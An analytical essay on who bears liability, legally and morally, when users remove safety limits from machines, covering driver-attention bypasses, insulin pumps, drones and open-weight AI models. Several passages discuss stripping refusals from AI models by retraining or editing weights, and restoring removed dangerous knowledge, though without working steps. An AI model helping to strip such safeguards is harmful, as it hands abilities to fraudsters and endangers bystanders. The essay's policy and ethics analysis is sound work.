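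Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. The basic test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models* by the law firm CMS. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a modification as an indicative case if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the computing power used to train the original, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields.

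The threshold is very high. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with the model's size multiplied by the amount of text. Retraining leaves the size unchanged, so reaching a third of the original computing power takes about a third as much text, or 5 trillion tokens for a model trained on 15 trillion. *Deep Ignorance* tried to restore dangerous knowledge to its models with about 300 million tokens, roughly 17,000 times less than that. Removing refusals usually takes even less training, and editing the weights directly takes almost no computing power.

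By this measure, hardly anyone who publishes an uncensored model becomes a provider. The European Commission intended most modifiers to avoid that status. Its *General FAQ* describes the status as exceptional, and a spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small changes should not be "unduly burdened".

Although computing power is a reasonable proxy for new ability, it poorly reflects the loss of safety limits. An edit that takes minutes could make a highly capable model answer requests it used to refuse, which might significantly increase its systemic risk. Because the computing threshold is only indicative, the Commission could argue that anyone who publishes such an edit becomes a provider, but it does not seem to have done so. Even if that argument succeeded, the publisher's duties would cover only the modification, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for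 GPAI Models* (2025) notes. Breaching those duties would lead to a fine rather than compensation for a victim.

In the United States, several proposals would make AI developers pay for harm. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes one of them, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that three members of the House of Representatives published in early December. The Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Neither the article nor the sponsors' November announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions models altered by someone other than the developer.

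Much would depend on the meaning of "unintended". If an agent deletes a stranger's records while doing something else, nobody intended the deletion. But if a fraudster removes a model's refusals and asks for a convincing scam, the model does what its user intended, though not what its developer intended. A bill that did not define the word would leave courts to decide whether the developer of an open-weight model is legally responsible for every altered copy.

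Other proposals deal with alteration directly. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in 2025, would treat a business that deploys an AI system as its developer if the business substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has written a model state bill that defines "substantial alteration" by someone other than the developer, presumably to separate the developer's responsibility from the modifier's. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes another bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. None of these is law, and federal bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

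### One injured pedestrian

Suppose a volunteer publishes a modified driving program that no longer checks whether the driver is watching the road. A shop loads it onto a small computer and sells the device. In 2027 the owner of a new car installs it, looks down at a phone and hits a pedestrian, who loses a leg. The pedestrian's losses come to a million dollars or a million euros.

In the United States, the easiest claim to make is against the owner. Drivers owe other people reasonable care, and reading a phone while driving breaches that duty whether or not the safety limit has been removed. A jury may also consider the removal reckless and add punitive damages, which insurance often doesn't cover.

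The shop sold a product whose main effect was to let drivers stop paying attention. A label such as "for track use only" would not help it much, because the pedestrian never agreed to it and the shop could easily foresee road use. The shop would still have a serious argument that the owner would have looked at the phone anyway, because drivers in the studies of partial automation did so with their attention checks working. The pedestrian would need evidence that an alert would have come in time.

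Suing the volunteer is much harder. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The court suggested in passing that software that fails to do its job might be treated differently. A driving program is closer to a machine than to a book, but this one did what the volunteer said it would, and the volunteer did not sell it. The pedestrian could allege negligence instead, and would probably argue that the volunteer knew how drivers would use the program. The outcome is uncertain, and few volunteers could pay a million dollars.

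The remaining possible defendant is the carmaker, which has the money to pay damages but whose attention check somebody else disabled. American courts have dealt with this problem for decades in cases about factory machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics machine, and a worker's hand was injured. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer does not have to make safety features impossible to bypass. The manufacturer is not liable for the design when someone later substantially alters a safe product and the alteration causes the injury.

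The same court narrowed that protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder whose guard had been removed. The court held that a manufacturer that could foresee the removal might still have to warn people of the danger. The jury assigned 5% of the responsibility to the manufacturer and 95% to the employer, but a retrial assigned a third to the boy. New York also makes an exception for products that the manufacturer deliberately built to work without the safety feature, which could matter to a manufacturer that supplies a switch for turning off a safety limit.

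A warning would have helped the boy, who had not removed the guard, but it would do little for the pedestrian, because the owner who bought a device to defeat the check would be the one reading it. The pedestrian therefore needs to show that the design itself was at fault, and would have a better chance of doing so in California, where a manufacturer escapes liability for a later modification only if it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

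By 2027, nearly a decade after the Autopilot Buddy, a weight for the steering wheel, no carmaker could plausibly claim that it couldn't foresee owners defeating an attention check. But foreseeing a removal doesn't make a design defective. An injured pedestrian would still have to show that a reasonable alternative, such as a check that an aftermarket device could not easily replace, would have prevented the crash at an acceptable cost. Replacing the whole driving program changes the car far more than hanging a weight on the wheel, and a jury might well conclude that the carmaker could not have prevented it.

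Juries sometimes divide the blame even when the driver was clearly careless. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman standing beside the road. The driver, who was using Autopilot in an unmodified car, had reached for his phone while pressing the accelerator.

A defendant's small share of the fault can be worth a lot to the victim. Suppose the jury awards the pedestrian $1 million and puts 70% of the fault on the owner, 20% on the shop and 10% on the carmaker, and the owner has $50,000 of insurance and no savings. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the pedestrian collects $350,000. In a state where any defendant can be made to pay the whole sum, the carmaker may have to cover nearly everything the others can't.

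In the European Union, the owner's insurer would probably compensate the pedestrian. Motor insurance is compulsory, and EU law requires cover of at least about €1.3 million per injured person or €6.45 million per accident. An insurer cannot refuse to pay a victim on the grounds that the car breached technical safety requirements. It may then try to recover some of the money from the owner, so an unapproved device could become expensive. In Germany, the registered keeper of a car is liable for injuries it causes even if the keeper was not at fault.

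The dispute over the device would then be mostly between the insurer and the companies, since an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claims. The shop could be liable because it sold a finished product under the new directive, and it is responsible for the volunteer's free code as part of that product. The directive doesn't cover the volunteer unless the project turns out to be a business, but national negligence law still applies.

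The carmaker's natural defence is that its car was not defective when it left the factory. But courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and the directive's introductory text extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A driver who drifts off fits that description, but one who buys a device to silence the alerts fits it less well, so the carmaker has the stronger argument in that case unless its check was very easy to defeat.

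The carmaker's position is weaker if it controls the car's software after the sale. The directive lets courts consider the period during which a manufacturer can still update a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A carmaker that can detect an unauthorised device over the network, and has already switched off features in other cars because of one, may have to explain why it did nothing about this car. If a court finds that a defect in the car contributed to the crash, the owner's share of the blame does not reduce what the carmaker owes the pedestrian.

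## Arguments over whether users may remove safety limits

A court can divide the blame for an injury without deciding whether the owner was entitled to remove the limit. Removing a limit can be lawful and still wrong the people nearby, or it can break a copyright rule without wronging anybody. The moral dispute involves five main arguments. Three mostly favour the user and concern ownership, risk to oneself, and limits that fit a person badly. The fourth defends limits for the sake of bystanders, and the fifth defends modification for the sake of openness.

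### Ownership

The argument from ownership is that owners may change what they own, and a safety limit is part of the machine, so a user who owns the machine may change the limit. New America's *In Defense of Hacks* finds this idea in the work of the legal commentator William Blackstone, who in 1765 called the "free use, enjoyment, and disposal" of property an absolute right. The computer scientist Edward Felten gave it a modern form, as people's freedom to understand, discuss, repair and modify the devices they own. Samuelson (2016), in *Freedom to Tinker*, builds on that definition.

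On this view, an owner may remove even a good limit, and needs no more justification for doing so than for repainting the car.

Critics can dispute both premises. Owners may not change what they own in any way they like. Even New America excepts changes that break the law or harm others, and Samuelson accepts limits on harmful tinkering. Carrier, a law professor who surveyed fifty doctrines of property law, found property less absolute than people often claim. Users also only partly own their machines. They own the hardware, but the maker usually keeps the copyright in the software, where most of these limits are.

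Those who defend a user's right to remove safety limits can accept that preventing harm takes priority over ownership rights. The ownership argument still helps them, because the manufacturer must then name a harm instead of saying only that the product is its own. A software licence may settle what the manufacturer can legally demand without making the demand fair. Felten complains of a "permission culture" in which contracts bind buyers who have never seen them.

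Owners therefore have a presumptive right to modify their machines, but only their own. The case for that right is strong against restrictions that only protect the maker's income, and weak where a stranger could get hurt. Samuelson's version of the freedom to tinker includes sharing the results, but owning a car does not by itself entitle anyone to supply thousands of strangers with the means to modify theirs.

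Suppose a drone maker goes bankrupt and stops updating its map of no-fly zones. Two years later, one airport on the map has closed, and a hospital has opened a helicopter pad that the map doesn't show. The drone now blocks some harmless flights and allows some dangerous ones, and the owner has nobody to ask for an unlock. The ownership argument is about as strong as it can be here, because the owner is no longer overruling a maker that might know better. The owner has a good case for replacing the map with a current one, but a poor case for removing the check, because it still protects planes at the airports that remain open.

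The case for removing a limit is stronger if a bankrupt firm made an insulin controller that works only with its own sensors, and the last of those sensors has been sold. The patient must choose between using an untested sensor and going without automated insulin delivery, and bears nearly all the risk either way. The limit may have been sensible while the firm existed, but keeping it now means the patient can't use the system at all.

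### Risk to self

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case for letting competent adults endanger themselves. By Mill's argument, if removing a limit endangers only the person who removes it, others may advise, warn and plead, but may not stop that person. One of his reasons is that people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else does, and outsiders who interfere have to rely on general presumptions, which they are likely to misapply.

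Much depends on whether the person understands the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* illustrates this with Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knew about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist might stop him even if he knew.

Many people who remove limits may not know how much danger they are in. The German press operators, for example, thought bypassing their guards was much less dangerous than the inspectors did. Other dangers are invisible to users. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* (Wexler, 2022) describes patients with stubborn gut infections who transplanted stool from relatives or friends into themselves at home. Clinics screen donors for this treatment, but a patient in a clinical trial still died in 2019 after catching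 drug-resistant bacteria from donor stool.

A soft paternalist objects to users removing safety limits only until they understand what they are doing, which is a reason to inform them. Health services have sometimes done the opposite. *Prescribing unapproved medical devices?* criticises the charity Diabetes UK for advising professionals not to start discussions about home-built insulin systems. Patients may take the silence for disapproval and hide their plans. They may also fear losing their supplies, and this fear has some basis. In a survey the article cites, 41 of 317 clinicians (13%) said they would refuse to supply devices for that use. People who doubt that these patients are making an informed choice should want clinicians to raise the subject.

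Hard paternalists have a better argument than that users are ignorant. People know that they undervalue future benefits, so they might agree in advance to a law that made them wear seat belts. Similarly, a user might be glad in the morning that a pump had blocked a request made in exasperation at 3 a.m. This is a good reason to make users wait a day before changing a limit, but a poor reason to forbid the change permanently, because someone who still wants it after a month of calm reflection has withdrawn the agreement.

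Removing a safety limit also rarely endangers the user alone. A driver whose glucose falls too low can kill someone. Mill would probably have treated this like his example of the policeman, whom society should punish for being drunk on duty but not simply for being drunk. By that reasoning, people may risk their own safety with their pumps at home, but they owe it to other road users to make sure their glucose is at a safe level before they drive.

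An adult's right to take a risk does not oblige anyone else to help, so engineers need not build the means. A company that sells an insulin pump with a fixed limit has not forced anyone to buy it. This argument is convincing where customers have a choice, but it is weaker for people with diabetes if every pump they can get has a similar limit.

When a parent builds an insulin system for a four-year-old, the child bears the risk, so nobody can defend the choice as an adult's right to endanger themselves. Pursuit (2018), the University of Melbourne's magazine, asked whether clinicians should support parents who do this. The child's position also differs from a pedestrian's, because someone has to choose a treatment for the child and all the treatments are dangerous. A lawyer quoted in Pursuit's *Regulating medical devices in the ‘Internet of things’* asked how the risk differed from that of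 parents giving insulin themselves.

A parent who relies on a program may be asleep when it gives a dose, whereas a parent has to be awake to give an injection. A four-year-old may also be unable to recognise low glucose or say what is wrong. But a parent who has got up every night for a year will make mistakes with a syringe.

Paediatric ethicists in Melbourne have developed a tool for such disagreements, the "zone of parental discretion". According to the University of Melbourne, it is used to weigh the harm the parents' decision might cause against the harm of overriding it, and parents may decide within the zone even if their choice is not the best one. A parent who understands the system, keeps its dose limits and stays in touch with a clinic could well fall within the zone, but one who raises the limits to avoid getting up at night probably would not.

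The parent's case is harder to defend when an approved system exists, but it can still be defended. *User-Led Modification of Standard Medical Care for Children* (Johnston, 2022) reports that Australian parents chose home-built systems over an approved one and said their children's diabetes was better managed. These parents had an interest in believing they had chosen well. The child's view also counts for more with age, so a twelve-year-old's dislike of the system is a stronger objection than a toddler's. *Emotional and Physical Health Impact in Children and Adolescents and Their Caregivers* notes that the international consensus statement on open-source systems asks for children's assent and engagement.

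### Poor fit

According to one argument, users may remove a safety limit that does them more harm than good. A manufacturer has to set the limit without knowing each user, and it may choose a level that suits the average user or one that will look prudent in court. Some users differ from the average, and the limit leaves some of them worse off.

A manufacturer's motive for setting a safety limit does not show whether the limit is appropriate. A company that fears lawsuits over insulin overdoses will try to prevent overdoses. But liability can distort where the company sets the limit, because a patient who can sue over one overdose can hardly sue over twenty years of slightly high glucose. A manufacturer that considers only its legal risk will tend to protect patients too much from overdoses and too little from the gradual harm of high glucose.

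A more serious difficulty is that users have to judge for themselves whether they are exceptions. Suppose a limit does 90 of a machine's 100 users one unit of good each and does the other ten two units of harm each. If everyone keeps it, the total benefit is 90 − 20, or 70. If only those ten remove it, the total rises to 90. But each removal by someone the limit was helping loses one unit, so 20 such mistakes bring the total back to 70. In this example, letting users decide benefits the group only if there are fewer than two mistaken removals for each justified one.

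People who find a limit irritating have a motive to believe they don't need it. The success of those who have already removed it does not show that others would succeed too. Early users of home-built insulin systems were unusually well educated and technically skilled, and *Prescribing unapproved medical devices?* leaves open whether less engaged or less technically able patients would do as well.

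Some claims of poor fit, however, rest on facts that other people can check, and a maker could build exceptions for them. A pregnant woman needs lower glucose than most systems aim for, a pilot may have clearance to fly near the airport, and a press may have no safe set-up mode. A driver's claim to be better than most is much harder to check, and an exception for people who believe this about themselves would cover nearly everyone.

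When a maker or regulator addresses the well-founded complaints, the removals that continue are harder to defend. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration said it would not enforce its rules against stool transplants for gut infections that had resisted treatment, and American clinics began to offer them more widely. Wexler reports that home transplants continued but shifted towards other conditions, for which the treatment was still experimental. Those patients may have been just as desperate, but they had less evidence that the treatment would help them.

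### Bystanders

A safety limit that suits its user badly can still protect other people. The argument for protecting bystanders is that people have a right not to be put in danger by others without their consent. Removing certain limits violates that right, so on this view those limits should stay in place even if the user owns the machine, understands the risk and finds the limit a burden. For example, a driver who removes a limit in order to read messages puts pedestrians at risk without benefiting them.

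Taken strictly, a right not to be put at risk by others would forbid almost everything. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would let any resident of a town stop everyone else from driving there, because each car slightly raises the resident's chance of being killed. It is also hard to say how small a risk must be before it stops counting. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick observed that a tradition that treats the theft of a pin as a violation of rights has no obvious place for a threshold.

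The entry partly explains why people may put others at risk by appealing to reciprocity. Drivers endanger one another, but each may drive in return, and this exchange is acceptable if it is part of a fair system that benefits the people at risk. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel relies on everyone else to stay attentive without doing the same for them. This breaks the exchange even if it adds no more risk than driving an old car.

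In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) looks for a solution by separating two ways of conceiving of risk, one based on how probable the harm is and the other on how abnormal events would have to be for harm to follow. If both matter, reading a phone while driving at speed looks much worse than ordinary driving. A queue of stopped traffic is enough to make the distracted driver crash, whereas an attentive driver usually crashes only after something else has gone wrong.

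Reciprocity also implies that bystanders have little to complain about when removing a limit exposes them to no more risk than the shared rules already permit. A drone pilot with official clearance stays within rules that apply to everyone, and a person whose home-built insulin system prevents low glucose is probably a safer driver than before.

One argument for letting users remove some limits is that someone other than the manufacturer will be responsible for the consequences. When the drone maker DJI replaced its locks with warnings, it said that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight. But holding the operator responsible protects people on the ground only to the extent that the prospect of blame makes pilots more careful.

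In a hypothetical case, a former racing driver defeats the attention check in her car because it keeps warning her while she is holding the wheel. She never looks away from the road. She then posts a video of a long, uneventful journey, and 200 less careful people copy her. If the removal adds one serious crash per 10 million miles for her and ten for each of them, and everyone drives 10,000 miles a year, her own driving adds 0.001 serious crashes a year and the people who copied her add a total of two.

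Mill answered the complaint that people who harm themselves set a bad example by arguing that the example does more good than harm, because onlookers also see the painful consequences. His argument fails for drivers who remove safety limits, since the harm is rare and falls on other people, and viewers see only a relaxed drive. Mill limited the argument to conduct that wrongs nobody else, and he accepted that seeing someone wrong others and get away with it can be harmful.

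The 200 viewers are responsible for their own choice. Still, the racing driver could have kept the removal to herself without losing anything she needed, so the objection applies more to the video than to the weight on the wheel. She may also overestimate her ability to supervise the car. Racing trains people to control a car, but watching a machine drive for hours is a different skill, which drivers tend to lose as they get used to the automation.

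### Openness

The last of the five arguments is that letting people modify machines benefits everyone, including those who never modify anything. Outsiders who can open and change a machine find faults that its maker missed or hid. If nobody else can change it, the maker alone decides what users may do. Society should therefore protect people's freedom to modify machines and to share what they learn.

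O'Donnell and Quigley (2026), in *Transformations in Diabetes Care*, make the case for home-built insulin systems. Anyone may inspect the code of an open-source system and suggest improvements, while manufacturers keep the code of commercial devices secret and restrict how people use them. Patients who share their own work also avoid the commercial route to market, which can take eight years or more and tens of millions of dollars. Although O'Donnell writes as a member of the movement, the two also acknowledge that openness has made it harder for the community to remain independent and sustain itself.

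User innovation is common outside medicine too. Torrance and von Hippel (2015), in *The Right to Innovate*, cite surveys in which 6.1% of British adults, 5.2% of Americans and 3.7% of Japanese had created or modified products for their own use. The Americans alone spent an estimated $20.2 billion a year on it in time and money. Most of these projects involved homes, tools, sports equipment and gardens, and few are likely to have involved a safety limit, so the surveys show the value of tinkering in general but not of removing limits.

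A critic can accept nearly all of this and still object to removal, because people can find a fault by reading the code and report it without removing a limit or giving others a working bypass.

One good reply is that some weaknesses appear only when somebody tries to remove the limit. Researchers learned this way that the usual safeguards on open-weight models stop working after a little retraining. Another is that a company can ignore a report more easily than a working alternative with thousands of users. These replies support modification by researchers and by people who put themselves at risk, but they don't require anyone to release a finished bypass to the public.

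Supporters of releasing open-weight AI models stress independence from a few powerful companies, and opponents stress that nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Each side has a valid point that the other tends to overlook. Closed models concentrate power even if the companies behave well, while open models give their abilities to people who will misuse them, even if those people are few.

A novelist might remove a model's refusals so that it will write convincing murder scenes. If only she uses it, her stories harm nobody. But suppose she then uploads the altered model to save other writers the trouble, and 2,000 people download it. If one in 500 wants it for fraud, she has supplied four fraudsters. If three of them would have found another copy anyway, her upload has supplied one fraudster who would otherwise have gone without.

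The answer depends on the real proportions, which nobody knows. Private use is easy to defend on Mill's terms, because he thought that for the sake of freedom society could tolerate conduct that breaks no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person. The case for the upload is less clear, because the victims are unknown, but it may be predictable that there will be some. The upload would be easier to defend if the model still refused to write fraudulent emails.

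### Who has to prove that a limit fits badly

Most disputes over a particular limit are about whether it does more harm than good. Often nobody has the data to answer that, so the outcome depends on who has to provide it.

Mill put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere with a competent adult but reversed it for children, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Risks to others call for a different default. The precautionary principle in European law permits authorities to act against risks to health or the environment that scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect but have not proved. If this reasoning were extended to safety limits, the presumption would favour the user when the risk is the user's own and the limit when strangers bear the risk. Good evidence should override either presumption, but the kind of evidence needed depends on the complaint.

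The easiest objection to prove is that a safety limit blocks a legitimate task. One example of a job that nobody can do with the limit on is enough, and the user is the best person to describe it. Proving that a limit interrupts users needlessly takes more work, because somebody has to count the warnings and check what the user was doing at the time. A user can keep such a log, though the manufacturer could often do it better.

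One user's experience is usually too limited to show whether a limit prevents rare disasters. Suppose a limit prevents one catastrophe per user every 50 years. Someone who removes it still has a 98% chance of getting through the first year unharmed, compared with 100% if the limit were useless, so an uneventful year is almost no evidence either way. A careful person can therefore sincerely come to believe that a vital limit is pointless. But among 1,000 users who had removed it, there would be about 20 catastrophes in that year, and anyone with records of them all would soon notice.

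The maker should have to publish how often a safety limit acts, how often it acts wrongly and what happens when people remove it, because the maker is more likely than any single user to have these records. Makers can fairly reply that nobody can directly observe the accidents a limit has prevented, and that details of its failures may help people defeat it. They could still publish totals without describing the weak points.

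There is good reason to ask manufacturers for evidence that their safety limits are needed. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission told Congress that there was "scant evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions", according to the FTC's announcement. The report covered restrictions such as glued-in parts, scarce spare parts and withheld diagnostic software. The finding shows that manufacturers can defend a restriction for years without good evidence, but it doesn't show that safety limits also lack justification, because a repair normally leaves those limits in place.

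Requiring individuals to meet a manufacturer's standard of proof can amount to a ban. Torrance and von Hippel give the example of a rule that anyone who modifies a car must crash-test it before driving it on the road. A carmaker could treat the test as a business expense, but hardly any private owner could afford to destroy a car to test a modification. However, an owner's inability to afford the test does not make the modified car any safer for pedestrians.

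Torrance and von Hippel want regulators to write rules that individuals can comply with very cheaply. The safety tests that comma.ai publishes for modified versions of openpilot already work this way, but no such test can establish that a hobbyist will be watching the road.
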